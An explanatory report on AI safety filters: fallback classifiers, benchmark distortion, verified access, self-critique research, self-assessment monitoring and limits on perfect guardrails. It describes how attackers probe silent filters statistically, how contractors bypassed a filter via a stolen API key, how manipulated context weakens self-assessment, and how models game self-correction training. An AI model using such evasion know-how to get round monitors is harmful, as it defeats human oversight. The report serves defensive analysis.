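Anthropic later suspended access to both models. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company prepared to restore Fable worldwide after the United States lifted export controls.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter and reported that the new one had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could now answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable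 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fallbacks can drop by 85% because the classifier has become better at telling requests apart or because the operator has decided to allow more. Anthropic did some of each. Its filter blocks what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, and the update made this margin thinner, which leaves less room for error when someone disguises a dangerous request. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for either version. The 85% drop is therefore good evidence that users are interrupted less often, but it doesn't measure how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any.

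The same caution applies to Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic says that its cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because it changed the rules to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. Later in September, Anthropic added a biology filter similar to Fable's to Opus 5.5, along with a filter for frontier model development. Anthropic has continued to release Fable and Mythos in pairs, and Willison (2026) records version 5.2 of both on 10 November.

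### Refusal, visible fallback and silent degradation

Fable has responded to flagged requests in three ways. Apps visibly switched to a fallback, the API (the interface other software uses to access the model) refused by default, and the abandoned safeguard made answers worse without telling users.

| | Refusal | Visible fallback | Silent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Sees the block and gets no answer | Sees the switch and gets a weaker model's answer | Gets a weaker answer without knowing why |
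| Someone probing the filter | Gets a clear signal from each attempt | Gets the same clear signal, plus an answer | Has to infer the filter's action from the quality of many answers |
| Evaluator | Can count refusals as failures or exclude them | Can separate the two models' answers if the logs record every switch | Can't separate degraded answers from ordinary ones |

Fallback is usually much better than refusal for an honest user. One commenter on the LessWrong post was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a paper, and found the work so good that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been notified. Fallback also suits risks where Opus can't give an attacker the help that Fable could, because letting Opus answer then helps the attacker little. It doesn't suit every category, and Anthropic now blocks distillation attempts on its Opus 5 models outright.

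A model switch can confuse users even when they can see that it happened. According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 check all of the model's input, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

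A refusal and a visible fallback both show someone probing the filter whether a particular request crossed the line. A silent fallback removes that signal. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of tasks of a certain kind, and 60% when degraded. A standard sample-size calculation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, calls for about 80 attempts under each condition. With a visible notice, one attempt would be enough. A determined rival could run all 160, although another commenter doubted that the comparison would be easy for someone who had never seen the undegraded model. An honest researcher who suspects that the model is degraded would need the same number of attempts, and has much less reason to run them.

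*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if silence is more robust, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover this. One difference is that the cybersecurity filters fire on a lot of legitimate work, and silently degrading all of it would leave many more people with bad answers they had no reason to distrust.

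Anthropic has since also tried to discourage probing by charging for it. When Fable launched, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic wouldn't bill for a request blocked before any output. On the Opus 5 models, it now bills for such requests if the biology, distillation or frontier-development filter fires. It says that this disrupts coordinated attacks and that these categories have its lowest false positive rates. Honest users also have to pay when these filters wrongly block them.

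### What fallback does to benchmark scores

Filters also make it harder to measure what a model can do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside groups' tests of Fable at its launch. Vals AI, which runs AI benchmarks, tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%, the second-highest on Vals AI's list. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, the score was 55.56%, which put Fable in 94th place.

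If both scores come from the same set of answers, the filters blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower bound is the difference between the scores, which is the share of questions that the filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly, so at most 44.4% can have been blocked. Fable's accuracy on the questions that reached it was therefore at least 89%, but this doesn't measure its knowledge of science, because the filters removed most of the biology and chemistry.

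A developer who uses Fable with fallback can expect roughly the higher score, and one who uses it without fallback can expect roughly the lower one. Neither score shows how capable the underlying model is, which a safety evaluator would want to know. Vals AI's overall index, which is a broad test, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when blocked questions counted as failures, so someone who saw only the index couldn't tell how much the filters mattered in science.

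On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks on a computer, evaluators reported that the filters interrupted about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models halfway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the difference in pass rates doesn't cleanly measure the effect of fallback.

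Users can also easily attribute an answer to the wrong model. The coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log rather than in the answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that once an API conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later turns can go straight to that model with no marker in the text, and they advise developers to check the usage record. The original silent safeguard would have given users no such record.

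### Relaxing a filter for known users

A filter has trouble distinguishing a vaccine researcher from an attacker because their requests can be identical. Verified-access programmes use information that isn't in the request. Vetting lowers the base rate of harmful traffic, so an even smaller share of flags on vetted users would be correct. The operator can then justify raising the threshold for these users or switching some filters off for them.

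In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users bypass its weapons filters on a small scale, after staff had checked whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how it protected its information. When Fable launched, cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists Fable without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters, so the exemption would cover only the work that needed it.

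Organisations can now apply to a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. According to Anthropic's help article, Opus 5.5 isn't yet available in the cyber programme. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives for users who haven't applied to either programme.

OpenAI has a similar scheme. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It offers a less restricted service to some institutions that already have service agreements with it, selecting them on factors such as biosafety and security controls.

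A student or a small laboratory may have trouble meeting requirements like these. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and keeping access equitable. Low-risk tools would then need little or no vetting, and fewer people would depend on an institution to vouch for them.

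Vetting can reject an honest applicant or approve a dishonest one, and someone can steal an approved account, so operators have good reason to keep records of what exempt users do. For Fable and Mythos, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. Some customers can't accept this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Anthropic has since announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer, and eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention until that system is ready.

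### Traffic that never reached the filter

A filter's miss rate describes only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biology filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The filters were missing there from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

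The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of when a filter would have fired. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even people with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known weapon. In effect, 50,000 people had the exemption that a verified-access programme gives to a few, with weaker vetting and no logging.

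Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the models' limits. The remaining 62 had neither explanation. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

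We would expect this from the base-rate example, since even a very selective search of so much traffic turns up mostly harmless cases. But staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the review is weak evidence about anything Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says that finding the gap makes it more likely that it has missed similar ones.

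An outside tip in April 2026 had already led Anthropic to confirm another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology filter blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off this access the day it learned of it.

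## Can a model usefully criticise its own output?

An operator can also ask the generator to check its own work. After the model writes an answer, the system sends back the question and the answer with an instruction to look for mistakes, then asks for a corrected version. This needs no second model or labelled examples, and the operator can repeat it as often as the budget allows.

Suppose a model is asked what an £80 coat costs after a shop takes off 25% and then adds 10%. Its draft treats this as 15% off and answers £68. A good critique would point out that the 10% applies to the reduced price of £60, and the revision would give the right answer, £66. But if the draft had said £66 and the model had wrongly criticised it, the revision might have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

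### From Constitutional AI to the first doubts

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used the loop in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a model less harmful. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They then picked a written principle at random, asked the model to criticise its answer by that principle, and had it rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they trained a model on the rewritten answers.

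The rewritten answers were less harmful, and most of the improvement came in the first round. It isn't clear how much the critiques contributed. For the largest models, asking for a less harmful version without a critique worked about as well, and Bai and colleagues found the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) presents a general method in which one model writes a text, comments on it and rewrites it, with no further training. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, which included writing dialogue and improving code. But the gain was close to zero on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT commented on its own solutions to these problems, and 94% of the comments amounted to "everything looks good".

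Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had GPT-4 solve 200 school mathematics problems, then review and revise its answers twice. It got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. They explained that some earlier studies had found gains because the experimenters compared each draft with the correct answer and stopped revising once the model got it right. This prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but a user who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model.

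### What decides whether a second look helps

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates what revision does to wrong answers from what it does to right ones. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the generator's accuracy on its first drafts, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

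Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and revision flips half of the flagged answers. Revision then corrects 30% of wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoils 5% of right ones (the harm rate). A generator that gets 70% of answers right gains 0.3 × 30% − 0.7 × 5% = 5.5 percentage points. With the same critic, one that gets 90% right loses 1.5 points, because so few of its answers are wrong that the corrections don't make up for the right answers spoiled.

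Revision breaks even when

a = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

which is about 86% here. Above that level, the operator gains more by reducing the critic's false objections than by making it catch more errors. For the generator that is 90% right, a critic that caught 80% of wrong answers would still cost half a point. A critic that caught the original 60% but wrongly flagged only 5% of right answers would gain three-quarters of a point.

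If both rates stay constant, repeated rounds also bring accuracy towards the same value, 86%. The generator that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9% over three rounds, while the one that starts at 70% climbs to 75.5%, 79.1% and 81.4%. In practice, the first round probably fixes the easiest mistakes, so the recovery rate falls in later rounds and accuracy settles at a lower level. This would explain why a strong model such as GPT-4 kept getting worse in Huang and colleagues' second round.

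### The two rates in real models

Zhang measured how one round of revision changed the accuracy of 29 open models on three tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations implies a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The table shows five of the results. The last column applies the break-even formula to each pair of rates.

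| Model and test | First-draft accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change, in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |

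The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it started with so few right answers that its score still rose 25.5 points, while the larger model's score fell 1.1. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors than the larger Llama but still had a net gain, because it rarely changed a right answer.

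The smaller Llama's gain is less impressive than it looks. Meta has reported scores above 80% for the model on GSM8K, so its first-draft accuracy of 17% suggests that something about the set-up kept it from working out its answers properly. The second attempt may mostly have given it another chance to do so.

The wording of the request also matters. In a separate experiment on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers. Average accuracy fell with all five. A neutral instruction reduced it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change spoiled more additional correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer may therefore make the answers worse.

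A very cautious check avoids this harm but may not help either. Zhang had OLMo-3-7B answer the 1,319 GSM8K problems, then asked it whether to keep or change each answer. The system treated unclear replies as "keep". The model solved 533 problems at its first attempt, and the same 533 answers were right after the check, so the check used computation without fixing any of the 786 wrong answers.

One remedy is to revise only the drafts likely to benefit. Zhang trained a small classifier, or gate, to identify these drafts from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the drafts the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising with the gate produced none of that gain. Zhang calls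 the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on examples it hadn't been tuned on.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. One condition might be "A is true or B is false". Finding a solution can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one only requires going down the list.

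Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared SAT with other tasks where checking is harder. They had five models answer and then review their answers without outside help. On SAT, all five improved, and the review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

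The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are shares of all answers, not the conditional rates from the formula.

| | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| BBEH, written answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
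| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, Haiku changed about a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and its score barely moved. On Humanity's Last Exam, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to change. That gain is poor evidence that Haiku could find its mistakes. If each question had five options, random guessing would score 20%, more than Haiku scored before or after revision, so even changing answers at random could have raised its score.

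To see which features of a task matter for revision, Stav and colleagues had two strong language models rate each type of BBEH puzzle on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning it required. The gain from revision correlated with both ratings (0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning). On puzzles that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, revision barely helped or made results worse. Stav and colleagues treat the correlations as only suggestive, since the ratings may reflect the preferences of the models that gave them.

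They also tested word games, including Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Some clues are better than others, but there is rarely one right answer. Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, although the other four models improved. A developer can monitor how often a model revises its output without knowing the right answers. If it revises nearly everything, its critiques probably don't distinguish good drafts from bad ones.

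These experiments compare two passes with one, so the two-pass method has the advantage of more computation. An operator could use that computation to generate fresh answers instead. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over independent answers beat a debate between copies of the same model when both methods used the same number of answers. Stav and colleagues didn't test voting, so their results don't show whether a second call is better used to criticise the first answer or to generate another.

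### Knowing that an answer is wrong, and knowing where

To correct itself, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, find the mistake and produce a better answer, and it may fail at any of these steps. In the coat example, a model might detect that £68 is too high but attribute the error to the 25% discount, which it had calculated correctly.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether a model can find and correct its mistakes once it is told that its answer is wrong. An oracle compared the model's answer with the known solution and reported only whether it was wrong. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its reasoning one numbered step at a time. When the oracle reports an error, the model names the first bad step, and the system deletes everything from that step on and has the model continue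 from there.

The method was tested on eight open models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Accuracy was 20–40% higher than with ordinary reasoning. The models located errors more accurately in numbered steps than in continuous text, and this advantage grew with model size. The benefit of this simple format change is useful to know about because earlier work had found that models could repair a mistake when someone pointed it out but were bad at finding it themselves.

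The oracle makes the result look better than it would in a real system, though. It guarantees a harm rate of zero, as in the studies that Huang and colleagues criticised. It also helps the model guess on the several tests that were multiple choice, because a model that learns its first choice was wrong has one fewer option to consider. Some of the gain came before any correction, because writing one step at a time can also improve the first answer. The comparison with continuous text is more informative because both versions had the same oracle.

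Without the oracle, the model has to decide whether its own answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues found that existing self-correction systems can then break more answers than they fix. They report that Thought-ICS still produces a net gain and beats two earlier methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification. The weak point therefore seems to be deciding whether to revise. This fits the formula, because a model that fixes many mistakes still loses accuracy if it breaks even more correct answers.

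### Why another model often checks better

If the main obstacle is recognising errors, a different model might do it better. Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own answers, those of closely related models and those of unrelated models, using nine tests that ranged from Sudoku to social science. They judged each pairing by its verifier gain, the largest improvement that unlimited resampling with that checker could give.

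Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Better problem-solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they didn't gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers or those of closely related models, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models.

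This may be partly because newer models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. Still, a difference between newer and older models would explain why an earlier study of older models found that self-checking became more useful as models got larger.

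An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, 12 through slips in arithmetic and 8 because it has learned something false. Reviewing its answers can catch the slips. A newer model that checks its arithmetic as it goes makes only the 8 errors that come from false beliefs, and a review won't reveal those, because the belief that produced each answer also makes it look right. A different model that learned the correct facts could catch some of them. But Kohli found a strong correlation between errors from different developers' models, which suggests that the second model will often have learned the same falsehoods.

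A model can also favour its own text for reasons unrelated to correctness, a bias known as self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) by having models judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those written by people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers trained the models to recognise their own text better, the models also rated it more highly.

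Self-preference is hard to measure on summaries because the model's own summary may be the better one. Lu and colleagues' questions had known answers, so when a strong model accepts more of its own wrong answers, we know it is making a mistake. But that measurement can't show how much of the error comes from self-preference and how much from false beliefs. The distinction matters to an operator because hiding who wrote an answer, or rewording it, might reduce self-preference but would not correct a false belief.

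Lu and colleagues also found that mathematical and logical problems gained most from checking overall, much as Stav and colleagues found for SAT. However, they saw little gain from self-checking on any task, whereas Stav and colleagues saw large gains on SAT. The studies used different models and measured different things. Lu and colleagues' checker could only accept or reject an answer, while Stav and colleagues' models could also repair it. Finding the one condition that a SAT solution violates gives a good idea of what to change, but an accept-or-reject verdict omits that information.

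### Training a model to check

All these experiments relied on instructions alone. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, but the obvious methods tend to fail. If the training rewards only the final answer, the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They began by training the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's output, so that there were still mistakes to correct. They then trained both attempts together, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

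Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it made a second attempt. After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% on the second attempt. Training improved the first answers by 7.4 points, more than the 4.4 points that revision then added. The method needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in mathematics but scarce for essays or medical advice.

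A developer can instead train a separate critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so each program had at least one known bug, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Reviewers compared critiques of the same code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind that reviewers preferred.

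For code containing ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. They did much better than ChatGPT did in the Self-Refine experiments, where its feedback was "everything looks good". Part of the difference probably comes from training, which rewarded the critics for finding faults.

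That reward also sometimes led the critics to describe bugs that didn't exist, and a false objection can lead a programmer to break working code. When McAleese and colleagues made the critic more thorough, it found more real bugs but also reported more false ones, the same trade-off as with a filter's threshold. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. This suggests having the critic look for bugs and a person check them, which is practical because each objection points to a specific line.

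### Judging harm instead of correctness

A model that miscalculates the price of a coat after successive percentage changes may not know how to combine them, and asking it to check its answer doesn't supply that knowledge. With harm, the model often does have the knowledge it needs. A model that has just explained how to run a scam, because the prompt led it to, can usually classify the text as a scam if asked. This is a reason to expect self-criticism to work better for harm than for correctness, and the results of *Constitutional AI* also suggest that it does.

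*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then briefly states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. According to Business Today, Anthropic has been running the system since June on a large part of Claude's traffic, and it covers every model released since Fable 5.

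The user doesn't see the instruction or the verdict, and Claude doesn't see either of them on its next turn. Unlike Fable's abandoned silent safeguard, the verdict doesn't change the answer.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. A language model keeps the intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The generator therefore only has to process the new instruction and write the verdict, while a separate filter has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The extra computation is less than 2% in real traffic, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article gives the verdict's length as about ten tokens, which would be 1.7% of an average answer in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues measured.

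According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. In the first, a stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example verdicts based on the full safety rules, and Claude learned to reproduce them. The training loss covered only the verdict, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful requests or answers in the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded verdicts that had a valid format, detected violations, put them in the right category and subcategory, and correctly recorded refusals. It also rewarded urgency scores for being close to the teacher's.

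### How much self-assessment catches

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with detailed instructions, and it needs much more computation.

The 78% therefore measures agreement with another model, not the share of all harmful conversations caught. If the stronger classifier catches 90% of them and self-assessment finds none that it misses, the true figure is 0.9 × 78%, or about 70%. If self-assessment does find some that the classifier misses, the true figure is higher, and some of self-assessment's apparent false positives are correct. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so there must be some such conversations. But if the stronger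 classifier is also a Claude model, the two may miss some of the same harmful conversations, which this comparison can't reveal.

Larger models seem much better at the task. Anthropic tested four sizes of model, and 凤凰网 reports a detection rate of about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest, again at 1% false positives. The 96% probably comes from a different test than Fable's 78%, so the trend is more informative than the exact rates. This trend contrasts with Lu and colleagues' finding that better problem-solvers gain no more from checking their own answers. Recognising a scam may depend mostly on general understanding, which improves with size, whereas the mathematical errors a larger model still makes are by definition ones it can't avoid.

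Anthropic also tested whether the model had merely memorised the categories in its training data. When Anthropic left out all examples of cyberattacks, or all examples of fraud, detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is an advantage over an activation probe, which may need new training for a new kind of harm.

### A weak blocker but a useful monitor

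Self-assessment did badly when Anthropic tested it as the only defence against deliberate attacks. Attackers succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard, 54% when self-assessment blocked what it flagged, and 25% with a dedicated real-time blocker. Self-assessment thus stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the dedicated blocker about two-thirds.

凤凰网 attributes the poor result to feedback. Attackers learn from a block which request was disallowed, so they can vary it until one gets through. A dedicated blocker gives them the same information, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the model judges the conversation with the attacker's text still in its context. A prompt that has manipulated the model into answering may also affect its verdict, whereas a separate classifier has its own training and instructions. The model also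 gives its verdict only after the answer, which the user may already have read.

Its false positive rate is also too high for blocking. At 1%, it would interrupt about 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifier does. Anthropic therefore leaves blocking to its other safeguards and uses the verdicts only to find accounts that need investigation.

A 1% false positive rate is much less of a problem when judging an account than a single conversation, because evidence accumulates across conversations. An account with 200 harmless conversations in a day would get two false flags on average, and if these fell at random, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 25,000. If half of the conversations were harmful and self-assessment caught 78% of those, the account would get about 79 flags. But some honest users, such as crime novelists, would collect far more false flags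 than others, so a person still has to read the conversations before acting.

Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends the accounts with many serious ones to its investigators. Attackers get no sign that they have triggered a flag. 凤凰网 reports that the system traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to one customer, whom Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In September the system led investigators to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster befriends victims and persuades them to invest. Someone who sends only one harmful request is much harder to find this way, because a single flag looks the same as the false flags that harmless accounts receive every day.

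## Why can determined users get past filters, and is this unavoidable?

Self-assessment stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and skilled testers have found universal jailbreaks for much stronger systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government research on more than 30 advanced models, describes weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute tested. Some of these weaknesses come from engineering problems that developers can reduce. Researchers have also proved that certain kinds of perfect filter can't exist, but the proofs are narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

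### Where the gaps come from

A filter often has less context than the generator. A classifier that reads only the answer can't interpret coded wording that the prompt explains, which is why Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers. Even a filter that reads the whole conversation can't determine who is asking or how they will use the answer.

A filter also usually does less computation than the generator, because running a second model of the same size on every request would be expensive. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read some disguised questions that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic's main classifier is a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. But a classifier can flag disguised text without understanding it, because strange-looking text is suspicious in itself. Most of the attacks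 in the study almost never got past Anthropic's deployed classifier.

Developers train filters on attacks they have collected or thought of, so an attacker can look for others. Filters can miss unfamiliar attacks even when nobody is searching for gaps. One of Google's probes, trained mostly on short prompts, missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

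Finally, a harmful project can consist of parts that are each harmless on their own. A burglar might ask how a common lock works, when a certain street is quiet and how quickly the police usually respond. A filter that checks each answer separately would be right to pass all three. Detecting the plan requires the account's full history, and the burglar can still ask one of the questions elsewhere.

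### Could a perfect filter exist?

Better engineering can narrow these gaps, but whether it could close them is partly a mathematical question. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and call a filter exact if it blocks every text in the set and passes all others. They prove that if a generator can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text is forbidden.

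If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as an exact filter. Conversely, anyone with an exact filter could decide whether any text is forbidden by running the generator with one prompt and random seed after another until it produced that text, then checking the filter's verdict. The policy must therefore be decidable.

A filter can always check an output against a list of banned phrases, but no filter can perfectly enforce a rule such as "Never output a program that deletes the user's files." A program might run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. Every filter for such a rule therefore misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and one that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

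The theorem limits real filters less than it might seem to. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. In principle, a filter could judge every output correctly by looking it up in an enormous list. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any given mix of traffic, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks as small a share of traffic as you like, although there may be no general method for finding it.

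But a low average error on ordinary traffic doesn't protect against an attacker. If attackers send a share α of all requests, get a forbidden answer with probability σ, and cause at least λ of damage each time, then

expected damage per request ≥ α × σ × λ

If one request in a million comes from an attacker, 5% of those requests succeed, and each success does £1 billion of damage, the expected damage is at least £50 per request, however well the filter handles everyone else.

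Exact control is possible when a policy restricts actions rather than the meaning of text. For example, a monitor that can see and stop every action of a running program can prevent it from deleting files. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will delete anything, because it can wait until the program tries. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend controlling an agent's actions over judging the text that requests them in advance. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with dangerous instructions that a person will follow.

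### Prompts that a fast filter can't recognise

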